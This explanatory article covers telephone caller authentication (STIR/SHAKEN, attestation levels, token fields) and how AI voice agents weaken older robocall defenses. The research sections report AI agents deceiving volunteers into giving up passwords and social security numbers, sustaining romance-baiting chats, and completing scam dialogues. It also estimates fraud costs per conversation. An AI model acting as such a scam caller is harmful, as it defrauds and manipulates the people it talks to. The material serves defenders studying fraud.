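# Telephone Network Authentication as a Defense Against AI Voice Agents

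## How a telephone call carries identity, and what a voice agent is

Telephone network authentication is the set of methods phone companies use to check where a call comes from and whether the caller may use the number on the recipient's screen. Companies developed it in response to robocalls, which are automated calls that traditionally play a recording, and voice phishing (vishing), in which a caller talks someone into giving up money, data or access. *Robocalls* (Altwlkany, Merćep and colleagues, 2026) cites federal figures showing that people in the United States reported losing $1.1 billion to phone fraud in 2025. The median loss, $1,835, was higher than for any other means of contact.

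The caller's phone company can authenticate the calling number by signing it cryptographically. Other defenses work alongside this. Networks can score calls by their traffic patterns, and an assistant on the phone can question an unknown caller before the owner picks up. Engineers worked out much of this when an automated caller could do little more than play a recording. A voice agent, by contrast, is software that holds a spoken conversation by phone, using either a language model with speech recognition and speech synthesis or a single speech-to-speech model.

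### The path of a call

A phone call passes through several companies. The originating provider puts it onto the network, intermediate providers pass it along, and the terminating provider delivers it to the recipient. If the call comes from abroad, the first domestic company to receive it is the gateway provider. These roles apply to a particular call, so the same company may originate one call and relay the next. Some companies sell phone service over someone else's network. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telephone regulator, has proposed rules that would call such a reseller the "initiating provider" when it deals directly with the caller (*Call Authentication Trust Anchor*, 2026). In April 2026 the FCC counted 10,872 voice providers in its Robocall Mitigation Database, where a provider must be listed before others may accept its calls.

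Each provider on a call's route chooses the next one, typically based on price, reliability or its own policy, and the caller has no part in the choice. The route matters because providers use different technologies. Internet-based networks set up calls with the Session Initiation Protocol (SIP), in which the originating provider sends a message that contains the calling number and has room for a signature over it. Older, non-IP equipment sends voice over dedicated circuits and often sets up calls with Signaling System No. 7 (SS7), a 1970s protocol that has no place for the signature.

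Adei, Madathil and colleagues (2025) give an example with six providers in *Secure and Efficient Out-of-band Call Metadata Transmission*. A call from provider one to provider six can go through providers two and four, all of them using SIP, and the signature arrives intact. Provider one may instead send the call to provider three, which converts the signaling to reach provider five's older network. The conversion removes the signature, so provider six receives the number without it. The signature can also be lost on an all-internet route. Internet routers forward packets, but phone companies commonly end the incoming session at the edge of their own network and start a new one to the next company, so that they can apply their own routing and billing. Adei and colleagues note that this often removes the signature too.

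The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2025), an earlier notice in the same proceeding, cited an estimate that as many as 57.2 percent of calls that may start out with a signature arrive without one. The estimate is based on a six-month count in which 42.8 percent of calls arrived signed. Some of the rest may never have been signed.

### Why the sender could write any number

For decades, the sending side of a call filled in the calling number and the receiving side displayed it. Neither SS7 nor SIP has a built-in check on that number. *Secure Telephone Identity Problem Statement and Requirements* (Peterson, Schulzrinne and Tschofenig, 2014), a document from the internet's main standards body, explains that this once worked because the classical network had a small number of carriers, which trusted one another to pass on accurate numbers, in some countries under a legal duty. Regulators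 also knew who the carriers were and could punish one that lied.

Internet telephony ended that arrangement. A company could now provide phone service from outside the country whose numbers it used, and a firm that had only been a customer could originate or relay calls itself. Anyone could also use a commercial spoofing service. The Iowa Attorney General's consumer advice page, *Caller ID Spoofing*, warns that these services let a caller enter any name and number for the recipient's display.

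*Secure Telephone Identity Threat Model* (Peterson, 2014) assumes that nobody can stop an attacker from writing a chosen number into a call setup message. Defenders can, however, give the receiving side a way to tell authorized numbers from unauthorized ones. That assumption still shapes the field. Call authentication adds evidence to a number but does not prevent callers from entering a false one.

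The number on the screen can be wrong for innocent reasons. Peterson describes gateways between internet and older networks that ignore the caller's number and send the number of their own line. Callers also substitute numbers for good reasons. A doctor calling a patient from a personal cell phone may want the office number to appear, and a call center working for a company shows that company's number. Caller ID spoofing, which means displaying a number other than the one the caller is using, can be lawful or fraudulent. US law forbids it when the caller intends to defraud, cause harm or wrongly obtain something of value.

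### Real numbers under false names

According to Peterson and colleagues, some fraudulent spoofers need to impersonate a particular person or company, such as a bank, while others only need to hide and can use any plausible number. Between June 2025 and February 2026, Altwlkany and colleagues ran a honeypot of more than 100,000 phone numbers kept only to attract unwanted calls. In 89.9 percent of the calls they analyzed, the displayed number came from the recipient's own country, which is consistent with callers trying to look plausible. The researchers interpret this as strong evidence of spoofing. Much of it probably is spoofing, but callers who had rented local numbers would produce the same pattern.

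Checks on the calling number cannot stop a fraudster who rents a number. Suppose a fraudster opens an account with a lax provider, receives a working number, calls a retired teacher and says, "I'm calling from your bank's security team." The displayed number is correct, so the provider could sign it honestly and every company on the route could preserve the signature, but the teacher would still be talking to a fraudster. The fraudster lies during the conversation, which call signaling does not cover. Peterson stated in 2014 that securing the calling number at setup involves no claim about who will be speaking during the call.

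In the same year, Peterson and colleagues warned that robocallers would keep switching identities if numbers were cheap and easy to get and whoever handed them out did not establish the customer's identity. When the FCC (2025) tightened its numbering rules that December, it similarly said that bad actors had used internet phone companies with access to numbers to get around caller ID authentication. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Weighs Efforts to Address Robocalls as Industry Pushes Back* (2026) reports that the rules had reduced some forms of spoofing, but that scam calls continued from overseas and through resold numbers.

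Voice cloning is separate from number spoofing. A fraudster can imitate a relative's voice while calling from either a spoofed number or a genuine one, so checking the number does not show whether the voice is cloned.

### How a voice agent holds a conversation

Most voice agents run the same loop. Audio arrives in short slices, and one detector separates speech from silence while another estimates whether the person has finished or is only pausing. Speech recognition turns the words into text, a language model writes a reply, and a synthesizer speaks it. The model may also call a tool, for example to look up a price or record an appointment. While the agent talks, it must keep listening so that it can stop when the person interrupts. *EVA-Bench*, a test suite for voice agents, calls this chain of separate components a cascade (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026). The alternative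 is a speech-to-speech model, which turns audio directly into audio, with no text stage that an engineer could inspect or tune.

Timing replies is the hard part for a voice agent. Across ten languages of widely differing types, the most common gap between one speaker's turn and the next is between 0 and 200 milliseconds, which is possible only because people plan their reply while the other person is still talking. An agent that waits for silence is much slower. *When Should a Voice Agent Speak?* (2026) found that in Turkish, pauses inside a speaker's turn had a median length of half a second, so an agent with a fixed silence timer had to wait 1.38 seconds after every turn to avoid interrupting more than a tenth of those pauses. A model trained to judge from the words whether the turn was over saved only about a tenth of a second.

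Engineers therefore set a target for the whole wait and divide it among the steps that cause it. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026), which covers agents that speak with patients, divides it among detecting the end of the turn, speech recognition, the language model, speech synthesis and any tool calls. *When Patients Cut In* (2026) allows about one second for the language model to begin its answer. That is too short for models that reason at length before replying, so voice agents usually run a fast model rather than the strongest its maker offers.

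The best external measurement comes from Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues (2026), in *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation*. They had a program play a trucker's recorded lines to three agents negotiating freight rates, and timed the wait from the listener's side over 77 calls per agent. The median wait for a real answer was 2.6 and 3.1 seconds for two cascades and 2.4 seconds for GPT-Live, OpenAI's speech model. OpenAI publishes a figure of about 0.8 seconds for the same model, and most of the difference was the audio's round trip through OpenAI's service. A tool call added roughly another second in every design. These runs left out the telephone network, which would add some delay.

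Other set-ups respond faster. In test drives for *Souffleur* (2026), a different OpenAI speech model, reached from a web browser, made its first sound 0.7 to 1.3 seconds after the person stopped. The conditions differ too much for a direct comparison, but a careful builder can evidently get the delay close to one second, and a filler such as "one moment" covers part of a longer wait. Popoca Moran and colleagues note that no standard states how large a difference in delay people notice on a call.

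Some agents still handle interruptions badly. In the same experiment, the trucker murmured "ok" or "uh-huh" while the agent was speaking, as people do to show that they are listening. The two cascades stopped at almost every murmur, and in 5 of their 30 calls an "ok" led to a registered agreement that the trucker had never made. This happened in none of GPT-Live's 15 calls. GPT-Live's error rate on sums of money was also lower, at 2.9 percent against about 13 percent for the cascades. Clumsy turn-taking is therefore an unreliable way for a defender to spot a machine, because newer designs have already largely fixed it.

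### What the older defenses relied on

Defenses against robocalls developed around the typical behavior of machines that play recordings. A fluent voice agent shares only some of that behavior.

| Older assumption | Defense that rests on it | With a fluent voice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Every call in a campaign plays the same recording | Matching audio or transcripts across calls | Gone: each call can have its own wording |
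| One number places a huge volume of calls | Blocklists, volume limits per number | Unchanged, though callers could already rotate numbers |
| Calls are very short | Scoring by call length | Gone for calls that people answer; unanswered calls look as before |
| The caller cannot answer a question | Assistants that ask for a name and a reason | Gone |

The volume assumption was already weak before voice agents arrived. In the honeypot data, the median calling number placed six calls in 254 days, and half of all numbers placed between two and five. A honeypot records only the calls that reach its own lines, so the true totals per number must be higher. The busiest 1 percent of numbers accounted for 24.4 percent of the calls, so blocking them would help a good deal but still miss most of the traffic. According to *Fighting Voice Spam with a Virtual Assistant Prototype* (2020), blocklists are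 also weak because they rely on past complaints, which spoofing makes nearly useless.

Call lengths are harder to interpret. Most of the recorded honeypot calls lasted under 20 seconds, and only about a quarter of the US recordings contained speech. But the honeypot played a warning and gave callers five seconds to hang up, which must have shortened many calls. Some calling software also stays silent until it detects a live person. After the honeypot began answering with a recorded message, it received far fewer calls, at times a tenth as many. Altwlkany and colleagues suspect that the callers' software had recognized the honeypot.

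Their most useful result for a defender is that callers who targeted the same lines at about the same time tended to use similar scripts. They grouped numbers that had called the same honeypot lines within 24 hours of each other, without looking at what anyone said. Transcripts from US callers in the same group scored 0.73 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical, against 0.52 for callers in different groups. A voice agent that words each call afresh would erase much of that similarity, but the pattern of timing and targets that revealed the groups would remain, because a campaign still has to work through a list of people.

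The most serious loss is the question test. Altwlkany and colleagues cite an assistant that asked callers to identify themselves and caught mass robocalls with about 93 percent accuracy, and a successor, RoboHalt, that held a short conversation and reached 88.7 percent. Both look for signs that the caller is a machine, and a voice agent that gives a sensible name and reason for calling avoids the obvious one. The agent still needs a phone number, an account with a provider, a route into the network and, if its operator is a thief, a moment when the victim hands something over.

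### Automated callers that people want

Many automated calls are lawful and welcome, so even a perfect detector of machines would not separate unwanted calls from legitimate ones. The FCC's definition of a robocall covers any call made with an autodialer or with an artificial or prerecorded voice, which includes calls announcing school closures and public safety information. US telemarketers may also use artificial voices if the recipient has agreed in writing beforehand and the call comes between 8 a.m. and 9 p.m.

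Voice agents add to this lawful group. Popoca Moran and colleagues tested freight agents from a Mexican project in which software negotiates with truckers by text message and calls them if 30 minutes pass without a deal. Clinics use agents to talk with patients. A bank can use one to ask about a suspicious payment, and a delivery firm can use one to ask for a door code. A thief can use the same software and voice to ask for that code.

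The clinic and the fraudster differ in who is responsible for the call, whether the recipient agreed to it, and what the caller wants the recipient to do. Different parties have the evidence on each point. For instance, only the originating provider has seen the customer's documents, and only the recipient hears the request.

### The order of the defender's tasks

Defenses apply at successive points along a call's path. The FCC's *Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) prioritizes having originating providers screen customers before they can place calls, since a call that never enters the network doesn't have to be caught later. The originating provider then signs the number under the STIR/SHAKEN standards and adds a grade for how well it knows the customer. Companies further along the path vet the providers that send them traffic and score calls to decide which to label or block.

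The terminating provider verifies the signature and may show a verified caller name, a practice called call branding. It must work quickly because, as Peterson observed, a legitimate caller is waiting while the checks run. If the recipient still does not recognize the caller, an assistant can answer and ask who is calling and why. During the conversation, software can listen for signs of a scam or a synthetic voice. The caller's words are the best evidence the defender gets, but there may be only minutes to act on them before the victim sends money. After a bad call, investigators trace it back from provider to provider until they reach the company that let the caller onto the network.

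## Estimating what automated callers can do and what a call costs

A carrier or bank deciding how much to spend on these defenses needs to know how often voice agents succeed, how many unwanted calls people get, and how much the calls cost to make. The evidence is uneven. Researchers have measured persuasion in small experiments with volunteers. Companies that sell call protection estimate the number of calls, and loss figures depend on what victims report.

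### The 2024 voice phishing experiment

Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024), in *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, connected a language model to commercial speech and telephone services and had this voice agent call 240 people. The participants were recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and had all agreed to join studies involving deception. Each played a secretary at a fictional company and could consult a page of information about it, some public and some confidential.

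The agent phoned every participant three times, in random order. Two calls were harmless, one from a courier who wanted details for a delivery and one from a company asking about a partnership. In the other call, the agent posed as a business partner, an IT technician or a personnel officer and tried to get the chief executive's direct number, the secretary's password or the secretary's social security number. The researchers did not tell participants that the callers were software until afterwards.

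The researchers tested four groups of 60 people, one after another, and made the warning stronger each time. In all, 124 people (52 percent) gave up the information.

| What participants heard beforehand | Gave up the information | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Behave professionally | 46 of 60 | 77% |
| Secretaries should not give confidential information to unknown callers | 35 of 60 | 58% |
| The same, with examples such as passwords and direct phone numbers | 23 of 60 | 38% |
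| Scammers have already deceived this company by phone, and staff must protect its information | 20 of 60 | 33% |

A general warning helped, and adding concrete examples helped further by about the same amount. Adding the story of an earlier attack made little further difference. Of the 116 people who withheld the information, 48 never flatly refused. They said they weren't authorized, or offered to pass the request to a colleague or take it by email, and the agent hung up. An office could require its staff to respond this way at almost no cost.

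Recognizing the AI did not protect people much. After the researchers revealed the truth, 82 percent of participants said they had noticed an AI immediately or within a few exchanges. At least 81 of the 124 people who disclosed the information must have been in this group, even if everyone outside it also disclosed. Some probably recognized the AI only in hindsight. Still, a secretary who thinks the caller is a bot has no particular reason to hang up, since couriers and clinics use bots too.

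The 52 percent is not a forecast for real calls, because the participants were waiting for the phone to ring, their role was to help callers, and the secrets were not theirs. The researchers also excluded 20 people who let a call go to an answering machine, which a real campaign can't do. No human callers tried the same tasks, so the experiment can't show whether software persuades better or worse than a person.

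Other flaws probably made the agent look weaker than its successors. It ran on GPT-4 Turbo, interrupted people who were spelling out a password, and once or twice read out a blank where the chief executive's name should have been. In a quarter of calls, its average delay was over 2.1 seconds. The effect of the warnings is more likely to carry over to real calls than the overall success rate, because all four groups faced the same artificial set-up. However, people warned a few minutes before a call are surely more alert than people who saw a leaflet last year.

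### Persuasion by text

*ScamAgents* (Badhe, 2025) used newer models but did not test them in live phone calls. It compared 50 scam dialogues written by an AI agent with transcripts of 50 real scam calls. Five raters, who did not know which were which, scored each on a five-point scale. The real calls scored slightly higher, at 3.6 against 3.4 for plausibility and 3.9 against 3.6 for persuasiveness. Agreement between the raters was only moderate. Transcripts also omit the pauses and odd cadence that participants in the 2024 experiment complained about, so the gap could be wider on an actual phone call.

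Badhe also ran the agent against simulated victims, simple programs that followed fixed rules and had nothing at stake. Some were compliant and others were skeptical or cautious. Depending on the model and the type of scam, the agent completed every stage of the conversation in 43 to 74 percent of runs. This measures how often the model kept going without refusing or losing track of the conversation.

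*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer test with real people. It studied romance baiting, in which a scammer befriends someone online for weeks and then steers them into a fake investment. For seven days, 22 volunteers chatted by text with two partners they believed were human, one a trained university employee and the other an AI agent. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

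Volunteers reported more trust in the AI partner on questionnaires afterwards (p = 0.007), and 46 percent of them (roughly ten people) did as it asked, against 18 percent (roughly four) for the human. The AI recommended a productivity app and the human a puzzle game, and they gave different reasons, so some of the gap may come from the apps. The human partners had six hours of training, while real scammers do this for months. The volunteers were told to chat for at least 15 minutes a day, so the experiment did not test the point at which most strangers would stop replying.

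The size of the gap is therefore uncertain. The evidence looks much stronger that an AI can keep up a friendly relationship for a week, at least in text, without the other person realizing it is an AI. Several volunteers had doubts, but ordinary excuses settled nearly all of those doubts. The result transfers poorly to a single cold call, because a phone caller has less time to recover from a mistake and cannot take a few minutes to compose a reply. It is more relevant to schemes in which the same "friend" calls every few days.

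Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 people who had worked in Southeast Asian scam compounds, most of them trafficking victims. All 34 they interviewed from late 2024 onward said they used ChatGPT daily, mainly to translate, polish and draft messages. None described a scam that ran from start to finish without people. Only senior staff handled the final stage, in which the victim pays.

### Counting calls and losses

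YouMail, which makes a call-blocking app, is the usual source for US robocall volume. ConsumerAffairs' *U.S. robocall volume reaches one-year high in July* (2026) reports YouMail's estimate of 4.35 billion robocalls that month. Telemarketing and suspected scams made up 2.13 billion (49 percent), and most of the rest were notifications and payment reminders. TransNexus' *Robocall trends in July 2026* (2026), using the same data, puts scam calls alone at 27 percent, up from 24 percent in June.

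Annual robocall volume has changed little in recent years. Telecompetitor's *Robocall volume shows little sign of decreasing* reports 52.5 billion robocalls in 2025 and between about 50 and 55 billion in each of the past five years. The total for the 12 months to July 2026 was slightly lower, at 48.7 billion.

YouMail extrapolates these national numbers from robocalls to its own users, according to *U.S. Consumers Received Just Over 3.8 Billion Robocalls in February* (2026). It recognizes robocalls by calling patterns, complaints, and audio fingerprinting, which matches recordings. People who install a call blocker may well get more robocalls than other people, but the app also plays blocked callers an out-of-service message, which may persuade some to stop calling. It's hard to say which effect is larger. Fingerprinting is also little help against voice agents that word each call differently.

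The headline total is a poor guide to danger in any case. Between February and July 2026 it rose by roughly half a billion calls a month, and notifications account for nearly all of the increase. Telemarketing and scam calls slipped from 2.16 to 2.13 billion, although July is three days longer. (This assumes that YouMail sorted calls the same way in both months.)

TNS (2026) analyzes calls for phone companies. Its half-year report draws on 1.9 billion call events a day from more than 150 providers with nearly 300 million subscribers, so it needs much less extrapolation than YouMail's estimate. Of the calls that had passed the check on their calling number, TNS tagged 10 to 12 percent as unwanted. It bases these tags on its own scoring, and nobody confirms them call by call. TNS's announcement gives no national total to compare with YouMail's.

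Loss figures are even harder to compare. The $1.1 billion that Americans reported losing to phone fraud in 2025 leaves out victims who were too embarrassed to report it or never noticed. *Oregon Pushes Robocall Crackdown After Americans Got 29.6 Billion Scam Calls* (Megaw, 2026) gives $2 billion, but for scam calls and texts together. WJR's *Despite Crackdown, Robocalls Remain Consistent* (2026) quotes the Detroit Free Press for an average loss of $3,973 per victim in the first half of 2026, but doesn't name the data behind it. The 2025 figure of $1,835 is a median, so the two figures don't show that losses doubled. A few people who lose their life savings pull an average far above the median.

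Dividing the $1.1 billion in reported losses by YouMail's count of 52.5 billion robocalls gives about two cents per call. This estimate is crude because a lot of phone fraud involves people dialing by hand, and about half of robocalls aren't trying to sell or steal anything. It still shows how rarely a robocall has to succeed for the business to continue.

There seems to be no reliable figure for how many of these calls come from AI. TNS describes AI-powered scams as surging and lists examples, including cloned voices of relatives and scripted tax calls, but does not give their share of calls. YouMail sorts calls by purpose rather than by whether they use AI. The FCC has ruled that an AI-generated voice counts as an artificial one, which makes such calls robocalls but does not create a separate count of them.

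Even a company that wanted to measure the share of AI calls would find it difficult. An unanswered call contains no speech to examine. A recording made with a synthetic voice sounds like AI but can't converse, while a good voice agent may pass for a person. Anyone who quotes a percentage should be able to explain which of these calls it includes and who listened to them.

### The cost of a conversation

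Prices are more solid evidence of what voice agents change. In the 2024 experiment, the deceptive calls lasted 109 seconds on average and cost 38.5 cents each. The synthetic voice accounted for 27.7 cents, the language model for 6.5, the phone line for 3.2 and speech recognition for 1.1. A US phone number cost another $1.15 a month. The AI services have probably become cheaper since then, as Gressel and colleagues described falling prices for model access in 2025.

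Suppose a campaign dials 1,000 numbers from one phone line and 100 people pick up. The phone company bills only answered calls. A human caller costs $18 or $6 an hour and talks for half of the paid time because of gaps between calls. A campaign that plays a recording invites listeners to press a key to speak to a worker, as a loan campaign that YouMail described in February did. Five of the 100 press it, and the worker is paid $6 an hour. Every conversation lasts 109 seconds. The wages, the 100 answers and the 5 key presses are illustrative round numbers, and the phone and AI prices come from the experiment.

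| Way of calling | Conversations | Total cost | Cost per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers at $18 an hour | 100 | $113.65 | $1.14 |
| Workers at $6 an hour | 100 | $40.78 | $0.41 |
| Recording, then a worker at $6 an hour | 5 | $6.33 | $1.27 |
| Voice agent at 2024 prices | 100 | $39.65 | $0.40 |
| Voice agent if AI services cost a quarter as much | 100 | $13.18 | $0.13 |

The 900 unanswered calls cost about a dollar in every row, which is their share of the monthly fee for the number. Dialing software made these calls nearly free long before language models existed, so a voice agent can save almost nothing on them. The agent replaces the worker's time, which saves 74 cents per conversation compared with a worker paid $18 an hour and about a cent compared with one paid $6.

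Without the phone line, the agent's services cost 35.3 cents for 109 seconds, or about $11.60 per hour of talk. A worker in this example talks for only half of each paid hour, so in 2024 the agent was cheaper than anyone earning more than about $5.80 an hour. This fits what insiders told Gressel and colleagues about text chats, which don't need a synthetic voice: trafficked labor still cost less than model access. If the AI services cost a quarter as much, the break-even wage would drop to about $1.45, and few employers, legitimate or criminal, could hire people for less.

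Some conversations fail, so a fraudster also cares about the cost per success. Figueiredo and colleagues estimate this at $0.50 when participants had no warning and $1.16 after the strongest warning. (Their paper's conclusion gives $0.38 to $1.13, but the higher range follows from their cost per call and success rates.) A short video warning can therefore more than double the cost of a success. Still, $1.16 is tiny beside a median loss of $1,835, although profit also depends on how many people answer and how much of the money reaches the fraudster.

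Low-wage call centers could always talk to everyone who answered, but a gang that relies on recordings reaches only the few people who press the key. In the example, switching to voice agents would let the gang talk to 100 people instead of 5 and raise its bill from $6.33 to $39.65, or about 35 cents for each extra conversation. It would not need to place more calls, so a monthly count of robocalls would not change.

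## Signing and verifying the calling number

The standards for signing and checking a calling number are together called STIR/SHAKEN. STIR (Secure Telephone Identity Revisited), from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the internet's main standards body, defines the signed token and how to check it. SHAKEN (Signature-based Handling of Asserted information using toKENs), from the industry groups ATIS and the SIP Forum, sets out how phone companies apply STIR so that their systems work together. Adei and colleagues note that the United States, Canada and France all require STIR/SHAKEN. The US rule, in eCFR's *Caller ID authentication*, has required voice providers, with some exceptions, to sign and verify calls on their internet-based networks since June 30, 2021.

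The provider uses a private key to compute a signature from the details of the call. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot produce a new one, and the check fails if even one digit has changed. The FCC's notices describe this as encryption, which is a little misleading because every company that handles the call can read the token, and the signature protects it only against changes.

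### Building the token

*Authenticated Identity Management in the Session Initiation Protocol (SIP)* (Peterson, Jennings and colleagues, 2018) describes how the signing provider's system takes the calling number from the call setup message, puts it in a standard form and confirms that the provider has the authority to sign for it. The system then authenticates the customer, for example with the password that the customer's equipment uses to connect, and decides under the provider's policy whether that customer may use the number. It also checks that the time in the message is accurate, ideally to within a minute.

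The system builds and signs the token, a PASSporT (Personal Assertion Token), only after that. The token travels in the Identity header, a line of the setup message reserved for this purpose. The header also contains a web address where other providers can fetch the signer's certificate, which holds the public key.

The sample below comes from Wendt and Barnes (2019), in *Personal Assertion Token (PaSSporT) Extension for Signature-based Handling of Asserted information*.

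| Field | Sample value | Meaning | What the receiving provider does with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| alg | ES256 | Signature method, based on elliptic curves | Uses the same method to check the signature |
| typ, ppt | passport, shaken | Kind of token | Ignores the token if it does not support this kind |
| x5u | A web address | Location of the signer's certificate | Fetches the certificate, or uses a stored copy |
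| attest | A | How well the signer knows the customer and the customer's right to the number | Reads it, with nothing in the call to compare it with |
| dest | 12155550131 | Number called | Compares it with the call |
| iat | 1443208345 | Time of signing, in seconds since the start of 1970 (here September 25, 2015, at 19:12:25 UTC) | Compares it with the call and the clock |
| orig | 12155550121 | Calling number | Compares it with the call |
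| origid | 123e4567-e89b-12d3-a456-426655440000 | Code for the point where the call entered the signer's network | Keeps it for tracing |

The fields from attest to origid must appear in alphabetical order. The signature covers the exact text, so two systems that arranged the same facts differently would get different results. Small errors matter for the same reason. The 2019 sample puts quotation marks around the time, and a July 2026 draft by Wendt and Barnes (2026), in *Personal Assertion Token (PaSSporT) Extension for Signature-based Handling of Asserted information*, removes them. (Both versions also lack two commas, so an engineer shouldn't paste either one into a program.)

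An investigator can use the origid code to trace a bad call to a customer or gateway, but only with the signing provider's help. Wendt and Barnes recommended in 2019 that providers generate a new code for every call, so that outsiders cannot work out which calls share a source. This protects customers' privacy, but it also prevents companies further along the route from using the code to group a fraudster's calls.

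### Checking the token

The terminating provider first confirms that it supports this kind of token. It reads the calling number from the call setup message and gets the signer's certificate. It then checks that the token is fresh (Peterson and colleagues recommend a limit of 60 seconds) and that the certificate was valid at the time. Finally, it checks the signature.

The provider must compare the calling number in the token with the number on the call itself. Otherwise, someone could copy a token from a bank's genuine call and attach it to a different one. With this check, a stolen token fails if the calling number or the recipient differs, or if the token is more than a minute old.

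Some genuine calls also fail verification. A company on the route may alter the date in the message, or the certificate's address may not respond. Peterson and colleagues therefore let the signing provider retry once with a fuller version of the token. The standard also lets the verifying provider decide what to do with the result. It may put a mark on the recipient's screen, pass the result to its scoring system or do nothing, whether the signature is valid, bad or missing.

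### Who may sign

Three kinds of organization control access to signing. The Governance Authority, an industry body, writes the policies and selects a Policy Administrator, currently the company iconectiv. The Policy Administrator gives each approved provider a credential and decides which companies may act as Certification Authorities. The provider presents its credential to a Certification Authority, which issues the certificate. In May 2026, the FCC counted 11 approved Certification Authorities.

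Certificates expire, so providers must keep presenting the credential to get new ones. The Governance Authority can revoke the credential of a provider that breaks its agreement, for instance by signing calls at a level the calls don't qualify for. A provider may hire another company to sign its calls, but the signatures must use the provider's own certificate, and the provider must choose the level itself and keep the written contract for two years after it ends. A signature should therefore be traceable to the company responsible for the call.

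The FCC has found that the Governance Authority lacks a conflict-of-interest policy for a Certification Authority that is also a phone provider or shares an owner with one. Such a company might be tempted to issue certificates to affiliated companies without doing the usual checks.

Adei and colleagues describe certificates as tying providers to particular numbers or ranges of numbers. The standard allows this, but Peterson, in *Out-of-Band Secure Telephone Identity Revisited (STIR) for Service Providers*, notes that common deployments identify the provider by a company code instead. The receiving provider can then be sure which company signed, but it has to trust that company's claim that the customer may use the number. The signing company uses the attestation level to indicate how much it claims to know.

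### Attestation levels

The signing provider chooses one of three levels according to the conditions it can meet.

| Condition | A (full) | B (partial) | C (gateway) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider put the call onto the internet-based phone network | Yes | Yes | Not required |
| It has a direct, authenticated relationship with the customer and can identify the customer | Yes | Yes | Not required |
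| It has verified the link between the customer and the calling number | Yes | No | Not required |

A gateway provider normally signs at C, since it has no relationship with the caller. A provider may also use C when it cannot meet the conditions for the higher levels. The levels do not reflect the call's purpose, so a charity might get a B and a debt collector an A.

The "customer" may not be the person making the call. ATIS's *A Framework for SHAKEN Attestation and Origination Identifier* defines a customer as typically the provider's subscriber, which may be a person, a business or a company that resells the service. An originating provider that knows its reseller well can therefore meet the first two conditions for thousands of callers it knows nothing about.

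Honest callers can also fail to get an A because of how they buy their service. Suppose a clinic gets its phone numbers from one company and places its calls through another. The second company knows the clinic but did not assign the number, so its own records support only a B. The FCC calls this a knowledge gap, and the same problem arises when a reseller is between the caller and the originating provider.

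The SHAKEN standard does little to settle such cases because it lets each provider decide what counts as a legitimate right to a number. The FCC believes some providers interpret that right too broadly. In May 2026 it proposed recognizing two kinds of proof. Either the originating provider assigned the number itself, or it accepts a delegate certificate, which the company that assigned the number issues to show that someone else may use it. In the clinic's case, a delegate certificate from the first company would let the second one sign at A.

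The levels do give some indication of whether a call is unwanted. According to TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026), robocalls made up 1.6 percent of A-level calls that month, 3.8 percent of B-level calls and 7.8 percent of C-level calls. A C-level call was about five times as likely to be a robocall as an A-level call, but A-level calls were far more common. The figures imply that every 1,000 calls that arrived included about five robocalls at A, two at B and six at C. A provider that trusted every A-level call would therefore let through almost as many robocalls as one that trusted every C-level call, though it would also deliver more than four times as many calls overall. TransNexus uses its own classification of robocalls, which will include some lawful calls.

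### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that the holder of a particular provider's key signed the calling number, the called number, the timestamp and the attestation level the provider chose, and that nobody has altered them since. The provider cannot plausibly deny this later, so the signature is useful to investigators even when the call was fraudulent.

The signature doesn't prove that the attestation level is correct. In 2024, for instance, the FCC found that Lingo Telecom had signed 3,978 spoofed robocalls at level A that carried a synthetic imitation of President Biden's voice. The signature also doesn't cover the caller's name. Peterson and colleagues specify that the signer checks the number and not the display name beside it, so a basic token can accompany a false name. A later addition, Rich Call Data, can carry a signed name. The basic token has no field for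 who is speaking, whether the speaker is a machine, or the reason for the call.

A voice agent calling from a properly assigned number therefore passes verification, as it should. Suppose a clinic rents the number in the sample token from a provider that has checked its registration papers, and the clinic's voice agent calls a patient to move an appointment. The provider signs the call at A because it put the call onto the network, can identify the clinic and assigned the number. The patient's provider fetches the certificate, finds that the numbers match and the token is four seconds old, and accepts the signature. If a receptionist had made the same call, only the time and the origid code in the token would be different.

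A scammer who calls from a rented number also passes verification, but the signature is a reliable record of which provider put the call on the network. Before providers signed calls, investigators had to identify that provider by asking each company on the call's route in turn.

Voice agents do not make signatures easier to forge, but they can make a fraudster's own number more useful. A recorded message badly needs the credibility that a spoofed bank number provides. Because a voice agent can earn trust through conversation, it may succeed when calling from an ordinary local number with a valid signature.

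### How many calls arrive with a signature

TransNexus sells call-signing software and has published monthly figures since 2021. In August 2026, 54.8 percent of the calls in its data arrived with a signature, the highest share it has recorded. Level A accounted for 33.8 percent of all calls, level B for 5.7 percent and level C for 8.0 percent. The three levels add up to 47.5 percent, and TransNexus does not explain the other 7.3 points. Some of the remaining signatures may have been invalid or unreadable.

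The share has risen from the 42.8 percent that the FCC cited in its April 2025 notice. Much of the rise came in July 2026, for which TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from July 2026* (2026) reports 54.3 percent, up 5.5 points from June, with 33.7 percent at level A. One large provider could have started signing that month, or the mix of companies in the data could have changed. The share rose by another half a point in August.

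The figures in GSMA's *TNS 2026 Robocall Report* (2026) look very different. It reports that in 2025, 85 percent of traffic between the largest US carriers was signed and 93 percent of those signed calls were at level A, so about 79 percent of all calls between these carriers had a level A signature. Between smaller carriers, only 17.5 percent of traffic was signed.

| Source | Calls it counts | Share with a signature |
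|---|---|---|
| TransNexus, August 2026 | Calls that hundreds of providers using its software received from other companies | 54.8% |
| TNS, 2025 | Calls between the largest carriers | 85% |
| TNS, 2025 | Calls between smaller carriers | 17.5% |

The two sets of figures are compatible because they cover different traffic. TransNexus averages all the calls that reach its customers, including those between large and small carriers. TNS reports calls between large carriers separately from calls between small ones, and leaves out calls from one group to the other. Neither set is a random sample of US calls. How likely a call is to have a signature depends on which companies are at each end of it.

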